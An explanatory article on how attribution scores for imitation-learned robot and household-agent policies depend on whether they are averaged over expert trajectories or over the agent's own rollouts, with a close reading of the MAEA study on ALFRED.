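# Attribution on expert trajectories and on agent rollouts: how the choice of states changes what an imitation-trained policy seems to use

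## Imitation, attribution and the two sets of states

In imitation learning, a robot or simulated agent learns a task by copying recorded behaviour. The result is a policy, a function that takes what the agent observes at one step (camera images, an instruction in words, its own previous action) and returns an action. Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to that action. Researchers use these methods to find out, for instance, whether a robot that appears to follow instructions would have made the same movements without them. Each score applies to a single step, so a claim about the policy as a whole requires averaging over many steps. Those steps can come from recordings of an expert doing the task or from episodes in which the policy itself is in control, and the two averages can differ.

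### Behaviour cloning

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, follow a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. To teach it by behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a person steers the arm through the chore many times while a computer stores, for every step, the observations and the command the person gave. One such recording is an expert trajectory. (In a simulated kitchen the expert may instead be a planning program that knows where every object is.) Training then treats the recordings as a heap of separate examples and adjusts the policy until it gives the recorded commands a high probability. In the notation of Gao and colleagues it minimises

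−E[log π(a | h, g)],

where a is the expert's action, h the observations so far, g the task, and π(a | h, g) the probability that the policy gives to that action. The average runs over the demonstrations. Nothing in the formula measures whether the cup ends up clean.

In a rollout, the trained policy controls the arm, so its actions determine what the camera shows next. Under teacher forcing, the policy receives the expert's recorded image and previous action at every step, regardless of what it predicted earlier. Even if it would have closed the gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup's handle, the next image still shows the cup in the gripper.

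A small example from sequence prediction gives an idea of how much this can hide. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a result of Kääriäinen's about a predictor that errs with probability ε when it receives the correct previous item. Fed its own previous output instead, it can make

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

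errors on average over T steps. The formula fits a two-valued sequence in which one slip makes everything after it wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. With ε at 1% and T at 100 it comes to about 29 errors. Under teacher forcing the same predictor makes one.

### Scoring the inputs

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "attribution" for scores on inputs, internal components and training examples. Here it means how much an input contributed, measured either at the input itself or at the internal activations that carry it. It excludes scores on training examples, which identify the demonstrations that shaped the policy.

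A toy policy has two inputs, a visual signal v and a signal p for the previous action. The strength of its command "close the gripper" is f(v, p) = v² + 3p.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, as defined in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022). At v = 2 and p = 1 the slopes are 4 and 3, so vision scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the previous action scores 3 × 1 = 3. Vision's share is 8/11, or 0.73. If the camera signal fades to v = 0.5 while p stays at 1, the scores become 0.5 and 3, and vision's share drops to 0.14. The policy is the same function in both cases, so the choice of states alone can change how much it seems to rely on vision.

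The method takes little compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for every input. It is also local, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the output were min(1, v + p) instead. At v = 2 and p = 1, the output is at its maximum, so both slopes and both scores are zero, although setting both inputs to zero would reduce the output to zero.

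Masking takes an input away and measures the change in the output. Zhang and colleagues describe an early version for images, in which a grey square covers one patch of the picture after another. For the first toy policy at v = 2 and p = 1, setting v to zero lowers the output from 7 to 3, and setting p to zero lowers it from 7 to 4. Vision's share is therefore 4/7, or 0.57, compared with 0.73 under gradient times input. For the policy with the ceiling, masking one input at a time also gives both inputs a score of zero, because either input alone keeps the output at 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. It gives each of the two inputs a score of one half, but the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of inputs.

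Removing an input also requires choosing what replaces it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists zeros, the average input, a random sample from the training data and a blurred image as the usual replacements. Each gives a different score. A blacked-out camera frame is also unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the action may change partly because the frame is unfamiliar, not only because its content is missing. So even on an expert trajectory, masking takes the policy outside the expert's states for one prediction.

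Activation patching tests which parts of a policy's network carry the information behind an action. A researcher runs the policy on an ordinary scene and stores the activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an action. The researcher then runs the policy on a corrupted scene, say one with the cup edited out, and repeats that run with the stored activations of one component put back. If the original action returns, that component carried the information about the cup. Doing this for all the activations that belong to one modality (one kind of input, such as vision or language) gives a score for that modality. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement without a separate run for each one.

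None of this settles which method is right. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A comparison between expert states and rollout states therefore means little unless both use the same method, stand-in and scaling.

### One score, two averages

Write s for a state, meaning here everything the policy receives at a step, including any history or previous action. Write α(s) for the score of one input in that state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 as vision's share does above. The averaged score is

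A_d = E_{s∼d}[α(s)],

where d, the state distribution, fixes how often each state occurs in the average. To draw from d_expert, pick a random step of a random expert trajectory. To draw from d_policy, pick a random step of a random rollout. Every step has the same weight, so an agent that spends most of an episode pushing against a table fills most of its own average with that.

A_expert and A_policy differ by at most the total variation distance between d_expert and d_policy. This distance is half the sum of |d_expert(s) − d_policy(s)| over all states, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. To prove the bound, write A_expert − A_policy as the sum over all states of (d_expert(s) − d_policy(s)) · α(s). Dropping the negative terms and replacing α(s) with 1 in the rest can only raise this sum. The result is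 the sum of d_expert(s) − d_policy(s) over the states where it is positive, which equals the total variation distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the same bound for A_policy − A_expert.

So if the distributions differ by 0.02, the averages differ by at most 0.02, and it matters little which distribution a study used. When the distributions are far apart, the averages can differ a lot, but they don't have to. Suppose every expert state and half the steps of a rollout resemble the toy state with v = 2, and the other half of the steps resemble the one with v = 0.5. By gradient times input, vision's average share is then 0.73 on expert trajectories and 0.44 on rollouts, a difference of 0.29 where the limit is 0.5. If the policy's score were 0.73 in every state, the two averages would be equal.

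The limit is crude for camera images because total variation counts two pictures as entirely different states even if the cup has moved by only a millimetre. Two sets of photographs can therefore look alike and still be as far apart as possible by this measure. A more useful limit applies when the score α changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The averages then differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Gradient scores do not always change that smoothly. Raw gradient maps are noisy, which is why SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

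### How the distributions come apart

Gao and colleagues give the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leaves the cup hanging at an angle that no demonstration shows. Because the policy was not trained on such an image, its next command is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong command takes the arm further from anything in the demonstrations, a process called compounding error.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert an imitation-trained policy can do when it acts on its own. The bound assumes that an episode lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. If ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's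 by at most T²ε. Under teacher forcing, the expected number of wrong actions is only Tε.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the episode length, T. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, its first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the policy never recovers and loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Summed over t, the expected loss is at most T or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With an error rate of 1%, each doubling of the episode length more than triples this loss, from 3.0 steps in an episode of 25 to 10.9 in one of 50 and 37.2 in one of 100.

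The same reasoning limits how much average attribution scores can differ between expert trajectories and rollouts. Until the first wrong action, a rollout passes through the same states as the expert would have. At step t, the two state distributions can therefore differ by at most the probability that an error has already happened, 1 − (1 − ε)^(t−1). With an error rate of 1%, this bound averages 0.21 over a 50-step episode, so the two averages of any score between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 0.21. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.024. For a 500-step chore at 1%, it is 0.80, which barely constrains the scores. A policy can therefore look accurate on expert trajectories and still spend most of a long episode in states that its own errors led to.

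Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the extra cost does grow with T², as the quadratic bound allows. However, Rajaraman and colleagues note that on the imitation example Ross and Bagnell constructed, behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows that a policy with a given error rate can do badly, but not that behaviour cloning will produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no learner can avoid quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert during practice.

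Questioning the expert is nonetheless the standard remedy. DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues, begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. It then rolls out the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached, adds those answers to the training data, retrains on everything, and repeats. Its guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now measured on the states visited during training and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the robot drops a sponge, u is small because the expert can pick it up within a few steps, but if it breaks a glass, the expert cannot repair it and u can be as large as T. The bound is then quadratic in T again, which is consistent with the worst-case result.

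Current robot projects use variants in which a supervisor takes over instead of labelling every step. The navigation policy in *InfraVLA* (2026) runs until the robot strays more than a set distance from the demonstrated path. A supervisor then takes control at a random step between the last one close to the path and the one where the robot strayed too far, and drives it back. Only the drive back goes into the training data. The policy therefore learns from states that no ordinary demonstration contains, and an attribution average over the original expert trajectories leaves those states out.

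### Continuous actions

The quadratic bound depends on counting each action as either right or wrong, which suits a simulated agent with a dozen commands. A robot arm that chooses forces and angles from a continuous range will almost never reproduce the expert's action exactly, so its error rate by this count is close to 100% however well it has learned. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show this with a class of simple functions that a learner can fit to an average error of 1/n from n samples while still missing the exact value every time.

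Their main result is that execution error can grow exponentially with the number of steps T, which is much worse than quadratic growth. They consider systems in which the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast, both when the controls are at zero and when the expert is in charge. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, for some problems of this kind, every learner that uses only demonstrations and returns a similarly simple policy has an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may vary between states. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

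The argument depends on the learner not knowing the physics. There are two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and too few demonstrations to tell the worlds apart. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not imitate either expert. Whatever policy the learner uses to imitate the expert, small errors grow in one of the two worlds.

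The result does not rule out several approaches, some of which robot builders already use. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction no longer works against policies that execute a whole chunk of predicted actions before taking a new observation, or whose randomness depends on the state, as in diffusion policies (which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one). Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also limit the error, even for plain behaviour cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies this last idea by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, which yields the corrections a policy needs without repeatedly querying the expert. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable by itself, exponential growth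 in error is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that only watches the expert.

These statements describe worst cases, and measured effects on a particular task can be milder. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies to screw a leg onto a simulated table. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, the policy did best when it executed four actions between camera observations, which they interpreted as a sign that compounding error mattered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best setting only slightly towards more frequent observations. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections mostly repaired missed insertions and failed screwing. They also trained policies on a scripted expert that paused and repeated alignment motions, with timing that could not be inferred from two camera frames.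 These policies kept lining up the leg without inserting it. Because those motions resemble the demonstrations, d_policy differs from d_expert here mainly in that familiar states occur far too often. A check for unfamiliar images could therefore miss the difference.

### What each average answers

A_expert measures which inputs the policy uses in states the expert visits, and A_policy measures the same thing in states the policy reaches itself. The two values will be close if the policy almost always succeeds along the expert's route. If the policy is weak, they can diverge, and then neither is a noisy estimate of the other.

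Expert states are useful for comparing policies. Every policy receives the same images and instructions, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between the policies. In rollouts, the states also differ from policy to policy. If vision scores 0.7 for one robot and 0.4 for another, the second may depend less on its camera in general, or it may have spent the episode facing a wall. For this reason, an attribution study of household agents on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated chores, used only expert trajectories. However, an average over expert trajectories leaves out the steps where the agent made its own mistakes. Explaining why a robot let go of a cup requires the rollout scores from just before the cup fell.

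## A study of household agents that analysed expert trajectories only

In *MAEA*, Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) measured how much the camera image, the instruction and the previous action contribute to the decisions of four policies for simulated housework. The policies date from 2019 to 2021 and later agents do far better, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The study is still relevant here because Jain and colleagues state that they left out rollouts and explain why.

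### The ALFRED benchmark

All four policies were trained on *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark with seven kinds of chore in 120 simulated rooms. To put a hot potato slice on the counter, for instance, an agent has to find a knife, slice a potato and heat a slice in the microwave. A planning program produced the 8,055 expert trajectories, which average 50 steps. The planner had access to the position of every object and the effect of every action, so the expert goes to the knife without searching for it. At least three people watched a video of each trajectory, and each wrote a goal and step-by-step instructions for it, which gave 25,743 sets of instructions.

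A policy receives much less information, only the view from the agent's own camera and the written instructions. At each step it picks one of 13 actions. Five move the agent or turn its camera, seven handle objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and Stop ends the episode. To handle an object, the policy must also mark the object's pixels in the image.

Shridhar and colleagues end an episode once it exceeds 1,000 steps or more than 10 actions have failed. Bumping into a wall and trying to pick up a counter top both count as failed actions. An agent that keeps walking into a wall is therefore stopped after its eleventh bump, but one that keeps turning left and right in the middle of the room has no failed actions and can continue for 1,000 steps, twenty times the length of an average expert trajectory.

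A task counts as done only if every object ends up in the right place and condition. People who steered the agent by keyboard and mouse completed 91% of 100 test tasks. Policies are tested in seen rooms, which also occur in the training data but with different demonstrations, and in unseen rooms, which are new to the policy.

### Four policies and their success rates

Shridhar and colleagues trained the policy that Jain and colleagues call the Baseline. It is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It almost never finished a task. Sometimes it lost track of what it had already done and heated the same egg several times.

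Singh, Bhambri and colleagues (2021), in *Factorizing Perception and Policy for Interactive Instruction Following*, built MOCA, also a recurrent policy, with one stream for choosing the action and another for finding the object. They point out that a policy trained only on faultless demonstrations has no example of getting away from a wall or table that blocks its path. So they added a test-time rule that if the image features barely change after an action, the agent rules out that action and takes the next best one. Without this rule, success on the validation tasks falls from 25.85% to 20.00% in seen rooms and from 5.36% to 3.53% in unseen ones.

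The Episodic Transformer (ET) receives every camera frame since the start of the episode at once, rather than keeping a running memory. In *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021) added 44,996 demonstrations with machine-written instructions to its training data and trained its language encoder on such instructions. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 33.78% to 46.59% in seen rooms and from 3.17% to 7.32% in unseen ones. At test time, ET uses MOCA's rule for obstructions.

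HiTUT divides a chore into sub-goals such as "go to the mug" and "pick up the mug". If the pickup fails, the agent backtracks and approaches the mug by another route. Zhang and Chai (2021), in *Hierarchical Task Learning from Language Instructions with Unified Transformers and Self-Monitoring*, found that without backtracking the agent's success rate drops by more than half, to 10.5% in seen rooms and 5.2% in unseen ones.

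| Policy | Validation, seen rooms | Validation, unseen rooms | Test, seen rooms | Test, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.70% | 0.00% | 3.98% | 0.39% |
| MOCA | 25.85% | 5.36% | 26.81% | 7.65% |
| ET | 46.59% | 7.32% | 38.42% | 8.57% |
| HiTUT | 25.24% | 12.44% | 21.27% | 13.87% |

Jain and colleagues call HiTUT the best-performing of the four, which is true in unseen rooms. But they measured the attribution shares in seen rooms, where ET succeeded nearly twice as often as HiTUT, and MOCA also did slightly better than HiTUT. Any link between a policy's attribution and its quality therefore depends on whether quality is measured in seen or unseen rooms.

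Success rates have since risen, most of all in unseen rooms. *AtomTree* (2026) compares agents including CAPEAM, which completes 47.36% of test tasks in seen rooms and 43.69% in unseen ones. *RePlan-Bot* (2026) reports 49.23% in seen rooms. AtomTree's own agent plans with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, and is not trained on ALFRED trajectories, so there is no particular reason to expect the expert's states to be more familiar to it than other states.

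A high success rate does not show which inputs an agent uses. ALFWorld turns ALFRED's chores into text games, and trained language agents complete about 90% of them. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits cupboards and tables in a fixed order and checks only whether the target is there. The script solves every unseen game. Chen and Chen also tested six open language models, and the strongest still solved 75% of the unseen games with every observation emptied. Testing whether an agent uses its observations requires a different measurement, and Jain and colleagues proposed attribution for ALFRED's policies.

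### From gradients to percentages

Each policy first encodes the image, the instruction and the previous action separately, and then merges them at what Jain and colleagues call the fusion layer. They apply gradient times input to the features that arrive there:

α_i = x_i · ∂(max f(x)) / ∂x_i

Here x_i is one feature, f(x) is the list of action probabilities, and max picks out the largest. The slope is multiplied by x_i because image and word features can have very different scales, which the slope alone would not take into account. The method does not explain what happens before the fusion layer, so if the image encoder has already lost the information about the mug, the visual score will not show this.

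A modality has many features, so Jain and colleagues pool their scores with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Each modality's percentage is its share of the total across modalities. Suppose vision has one feature with a score of 3 and language has nine features with a score of 1 each. Under L2 both modalities score 3, or 50%. Adding up absolute values instead would give language 75%, and taking the largest value would give vision 75%. Jain and colleagues prefer L2 because taking the largest value ignores all other features, whereas a plain sum lets many near-zero scores add up. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature that makes the chosen action less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

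Jain and colleagues decided against dividing by the number of features because they want the percentages to show how many features a model's designers gave each modality. As a result, if every feature had the same score, a modality with four times as many features would get twice the L2 score. In their appendix on limitations, they write that a fair comparison between policies with embeddings of different sizes requires rescaling, which is hard to reconcile with the choice in the main text.

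The order of averaging also affects the percentages. Jain and colleagues describe their result as the percentage of average attribution, which suggests that they averaged the scores first and then converted them. If so, low-confidence steps carry more weight. A softmax, the function that turns a network's raw action scores into probabilities, has slope p(1 − p) at probability p. This slope is 0.24 when the policy gives its preferred action 60% and 0.0099 when it gives it 99%. All else equal, one step at 60% then counts as much as about 24 steps at 99%. Converting each step's scores to percentages before averaging would avoid this.

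### Whose action the score explains

Gradient attribution explains a single number. Jain and colleagues use the probability of the action that the policy ranks highest, even though the states come from the expert. For example, if the agent is in front of a mug and the expert picks it up next, but the policy would turn left, their score explains the left turn.

They considered several other targets. Using the expert's action would identify the inputs that favour picking up the mug, which the policy was not going to do. The gradient of the training loss would indicate which inputs the policy should use to imitate the expert better, so it would mix the inputs behind the policy's decision with the correction of its mistake. The predicted object mask favours vision from the start, and not every model produces one. Explaining the scores of all 13 actions at once would also have suited them, but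 some architectures do not allow gradients from every action back to the inputs.

The policy's own action is the sensible target for explaining behaviour. Using it also makes the procedure a hybrid, since the agent never makes the left turn under teacher forcing.

### The shares they found

For the main result, Jain and colleagues sampled 100 of the 820 validation trajectories in seen rooms. The 820 are sets of instructions that describe only 251 different demonstrations, by Zhang and Chai's count. A random sample of 100 would cover about 87 of these demonstrations, or a little over 4,000 distinct camera views at 50 steps each. To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, Jain and colleagues also scored untrained copies of each policy with five random initialisations. Their appendix gives the number of trajectories for these copies as 100, but the caption of the main chart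 gives it as ten.

Before training, the previous action received most of the attribution in the Baseline and MOCA. In ET, the previous action and vision received similarly large shares, and language received very little. HiTUT's attribution was already balanced. After training, attribution in the Baseline and HiTUT was fairly even, with vision somewhat ahead. ET's attribution went overwhelmingly to vision, and MOCA's went slightly more to language than to the other inputs. The Baseline's result is less certain than the others. The caption of a second chart, which shows attribution over the episode, ranks the previous action above vision, but the accompanying text emphasises the Baseline's high visual scores.

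Jain and colleagues remark that performance improves as the attribution shares before training become less lopsided. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only four policies, which also differ in memory, training data and recovery rules. The pattern also holds only when the policies are ranked by their performance in unseen rooms. In seen rooms the best policy is ET, and language had almost no share of the attribution in its untrained version.

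The policies' developers removed inputs and measured success in full rollouts, which provides a partial check on the attribution results. ET completed 33.8% of validation tasks in seen rooms when trained with both camera frames and previous actions, 23.7% without previous actions, and 0.5% without camera frames. This agrees with the dominance of vision over the previous action on expert trajectories. MOCA needs both of its main inputs, since its success in seen rooms falls to 2.00% without language and 0.12% without vision. The slight lead of language in its attribution is therefore little evidence of which input it could do without.

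HiTUT is the puzzling case because language takes a substantial share of its attribution, yet its accuracy in predicting actions fell by only 1 to 2% when Zhang and Chai trained it without language and gave it the correct history at every step. Both results can hold, because a policy may use language even if it could have learned to do without it. The list of past actions and sub-goals contains much of the same information. A small loss per step can still add up over an episode. In rollouts, HiTUT's success in seen rooms fell from 25.24% to 18.41% when it received the goal but no step-by-step instructions. Zhang and Chai removed different parts of the language in the two tests, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the states, but they are a reason not to judge an input's importance over an episode by accuracy on recorded steps.

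### Attribution over the course of an episode

Jain and colleagues expected vision and the previous action to matter most at the beginning, while the agent explores an unfamiliar room, and language to matter more towards the end. They found that the ranking of the modalities mostly stayed the same throughout, although visual scores rose and then levelled off in ET and rose towards the end in MOCA. They took this as a possible sign that models and training methods need improvement.

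However, the expert's states are poorly suited to studying exploration. Shridhar and colleagues note that the planner's demonstrations avoid exploration and follow shortest paths, so the recorded images come from an agent that is heading for the right object from the first step. A policy's attribution might shift considerably while it searches cupboards for a mug, and these trajectories would not show that shift.

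Expert trajectories suit another of their measurements much better. It tracks which part of the instruction the policy uses as the episode goes on. Each word gets a score w_i, the largest absolute value of gradient times input among the numbers that represent the word. For an instruction of n words, the focus centre is

c = (1·w_1 + 2·w_2 + … + n·w_n) / (n · (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)).

If all the attribution in a four-word instruction falls on the first word, c is 0.25, and if it all falls on the last, c is 1. If a policy works through its instructions in order, c should rise during the episode. It rose steadily in MOCA but not in the Baseline or ET. Jain and colleagues left out HiTUT because it does not receive the earlier instructions when it predicts an action.

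A rising line is the right ideal only because people wrote the instructions from a video of the same trajectory, so the relevant sentence comes later in the text as the expert progresses. An agent that spends 400 steps in front of a closed cupboard still needs the sentence about the cupboard, so its focus centre should not keep rising.

### The case for leaving rollouts out

Jain and colleagues explain in their appendix on experimental setup that they analysed only expert trajectories because they wanted relevant inputs from within the training distribution. They write that most policies seldom succeed and often end up in "irrelevant out-of-distribution states", for instance in front of a wall.

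They do not report how many steps their policies spend that way, but the policies' own papers make the description believable. MOCA gains almost six percentage points in seen rooms from a rule that only moves the agent away from obstacles. Newer agents also get caught in loops. *EmbodiExp* (2026) includes examples from EB-ALFRED, a later version of the benchmark in which a single command covers a whole action, such as picking up a knife. In these examples, an agent without stored experience repeats invalid pickups, or goes back to slicing after failing to operate the microwave.

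Familiar inputs also have a technical advantage. Training shapes a network's gradients around the training examples. In an unfamiliar state, the network still returns an action and a gradient, but these may only reflect how it interpolates or extrapolates from those examples, so an attribution score from that state is hard to interpret as a learned habit. Including many frames of a wall would therefore make it harder to find out what ET learned from demonstrations.

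Fixed trajectories also ensure that the four policies are compared on the same scenes. Recorded images reduce the work, since nobody has to run the simulator for four policies and five untrained copies of each. Researchers still score agents on recorded histories for such practical reasons. *Vanguard* (2026) uses 1,849 single steps from EB-ALFRED. At each step, the agent receives the correct history and picks the next action from eight options. *Embodied Interpretability*, a 2026 study of robot policies, masks parts of the camera image in recorded episodes.

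Jain and colleagues kept the inputs familiar by using the expert's route and, for the main result, seen rooms. These choices are independent, since an expert trajectory through an unseen kitchen still contains unfamiliar images, and an agent may wander aimlessly in a rollout through a seen kitchen. Jain and colleagues did include unseen rooms when they compared navigation with object handling, and found no marked difference in attribution between the two kinds of action. To learn whether unfamiliar images or the policy's own mistakes change the scores, one would have to vary the rooms and the route separately.

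### States the policies seldom reach

The percentages are averages over complete expert trajectories, which include states that the policies often don't reach on their own. The Baseline fails more than 96% of its tasks in seen rooms and seldom gets as far as taking the hot potato out of the microwave. ET fails slightly more than half the time, and many of its rollouts also never reach the situations in the later steps. The percentages still correctly describe what these policies would use if someone else had done everything right so far.

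HiTUT can backtrack after a failed pickup, returning to approach the mug differently. Without backtracking, it loses more than half of its success in seen rooms. Every pickup on an expert trajectory works, so the agent never needs to backtrack there. Attribution on expert trajectories therefore covers the network that picks the actions, but none of the situations in which backtracking helps.

Starting from expert states can also hide differences between policies. Shridhar and colleagues devised a test that replays the expert's actions up to the start of a sub-goal, such as fetching the potato, and then hands control to the policy. Pashevich and colleagues used it to compare ET with a recurrent network trained on the same human-written instructions. In seen rooms, ET completed 77.3% of the sub-goals and the recurrent network 75.5%. But in full rollouts, ET completed 33.8% of the tasks and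 the recurrent network 23.2%. Pashevich and colleagues attribute ET's lead to its access to the whole episode, an advantage that has little time to take effect in a sub-goal that averages seven steps.

The previous action is one of the three inputs whose share of the attribution Jain and colleagues report. ET receives the expert's previous actions during training and its own during testing. Jain and colleagues do not specify which they supplied when they computed attribution, and no code for MAEA appears to be public. If they supplied the expert's action, the input was always correct and always matched the image. If they supplied the policy's own prediction, then whenever the policy had disagreed with the expert, the previous action might be "turn left" while the image showed the result of walking ahead, a combination that occurs neither in the demonstrations nor in a rollout.

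The expert's previous action is also an unusually good predictor of its next one. An expert that has just walked ahead will often do so again, so a policy can predict many recorded steps by repeating the last action. In a rollout, the same repetition can keep an agent pressed against a wall. Pashevich and colleagues found that ET's success rate in seen rooms was 27.1% when it had access to all its past actions, compared with 33.8% when it had only the last one. They suggest overfitting to the demonstrations as one explanation. Another possible explanation is causal misidentification, in which a policy given more information relies on something that occurs alongside the right action in the recordings but isn't a reason for it. If the previous action receives a large share of the attribution on expert trajectories, this could be a sign of the problem or could be harmless, and we can tell which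 only by examining the states the policy itself reaches.

### Can it explain failures?

In the abstract of MAEA, Jain and colleagues propose using attribution to rank and group failures. Jain had hoped in an earlier master's thesis, *Towards Explainable Embodied AI* (2021), that such methods would help analyse failures in out-of-distribution scenarios. MAEA excludes those scenarios by leaving out agent rollouts.

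The study's only worked example of a failure comes from a single step. The Baseline correctly predicts a pickup, but its mask covers a microwave, a mug and a tomato together. The visual attribution map has high values on parts of the microwave and low values on the tomato. The map is useful for debugging the mask, but it doesn't show whether the episode would have failed, because the analysis never executes the bad pickup.

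Expert trajectories can still help explain how a failure begins. ALFRED's simulator replays actions exactly, so a rollout from the same starting point first departs from the expert's route in an expert state, and attribution can indicate which input drove that departure. Some departures are harmless, such as walking round the other side of a table. When a departure is harmful, the expert states include the one where the agent makes the mistake, but not what it does afterwards. An agent that bumps into a counter once and turns away may finish the chore, while one that makes the same first mistake but bumps into the counter eleven times will not.

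The method could also be applied to rollouts. Its score explains the policy's own preferred action, so it needs no expert answer and works in any state the agent reaches. If Jain and colleagues had explained the training loss or the expert's action instead, they would have needed to know what the expert would do in front of the wall, which is difficult to determine in ALFRED. Shridhar and colleagues explain that the planner would have to work out a new plan from each such state, and that sometimes no plan exists. For example, if the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge and the agent has sliced the only apple, no sequence of actions can complete it.

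The sub-goal test can be used to collect such states and still compare policies fairly, because every policy would start from the same expert state, with the same image and history, and then choose its own actions. Reporting scores separately for the steps before and after the first failed action would show whether the agent stops using its camera when it gets stuck or was barely using it beforehand.

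## How stuck episodes distort an average

Jain and colleagues excluded rollouts because weak agents are often stuck, for instance in front of a wall. An invented example illustrates how far the steps an agent spends stuck can move an average.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a household agent's previous action receives 15% of the attribution while the agent makes normal progress and 70% while it is stuck. A successful episode lasts 50 steps, all of them normal. A failed episode has 30 normal steps, then 170 stuck steps until time runs out.

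The 70% is at least plausible, because a policy that has learned to copy its previous action can keep walking into a wall. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives a driving example in which a policy that only repeats its previous action predicts all but one of the expert's actions correctly. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that such a policy can have low error on held-out demonstrations and still earn little reward when it acts. Some of this copying could show up as attribution to vision, since a policy can often infer its previous action from the last two camera frames.

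If the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 episodes, the successes contribute 10 × 50 = 500 normal steps. The 90 failures contribute 90 × 30 = 2,700 normal steps and 90 × 170 = 15,300 stuck ones. The previous action's average share is then

(3,200 × 15% + 15,300 × 70%) / 18,500 = 60.5%.

On expert trajectories, where every step is normal, the same agent would score 15%.

For the general formula, let r be the success rate, L the length of a success, m the number of normal steps in a failure and k the number of stuck steps. The share of all steps that are stuck is

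w = (1 − r)k / (rL + (1 − r)(m + k)).

If a_n is the score at normal steps and a_s the score at stuck steps, the average over rollouts is

A_policy = (1 − w)a_n + w·a_s = a_n + w(a_s − a_n).

| Success rate | Stuck steps per failure | Normal steps in total | Stuck steps in total | Stuck share w | Average for previous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 3,200 | 15,300 | 82.7% | 60.5% |
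| 60% | 170 | 4,200 | 6,800 | 61.8% | 49.0% |
| 95% | 170 | 4,900 | 850 | 14.8% | 23.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 3,200 | 900 | 22.0% | 27.1% |

The agents in the first three rows have the same score in each kind of state and differ only in their mixture of states. Comparing the rows could therefore wrongly suggest that better agents rely less on their previous action. Because a failure lasts four times as long as a success, the agent has to succeed about 74% of the time before normal steps make up half of the total.

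The distortion also depends on the time limit. ALFRED allows 1,000 steps, so each failure could contain 970 stuck steps. With that limit, even the agent that succeeds 95% of the time would average 42.4%. As k grows, w approaches 1 for any agent that ever fails. The distortion disappears only if a_s equals a_n, and checking that requires scoring some stuck steps.

### Repeated frames

A deterministic agent without memory that receives the same image and the same previous action 170 times also gets the same score 170 times. These repeats don't change the average score at stuck steps, but they make it look far more precise than it is. If the scores at k steps have equal variance and any two of them have correlation ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

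k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent steps. For 170 steps this effective sample size is 1.1 if ρ is 0.9, and still only 9.5 if ρ is 0.1.

Suppose the stuck score is constant within each failure but varies between failures with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Treating all 15,300 stuck steps as independent gives a standard error of 0.16 points, but the steps come from only 90 failures, so the correct standard error is 2.1 points. For the agent with a 95% success rate, which failed only five times, it is 8.9 points. Researchers can avoid this mistake by resampling whole episodes instead of single steps when they compute error bars.

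### Confident actions have small gradients

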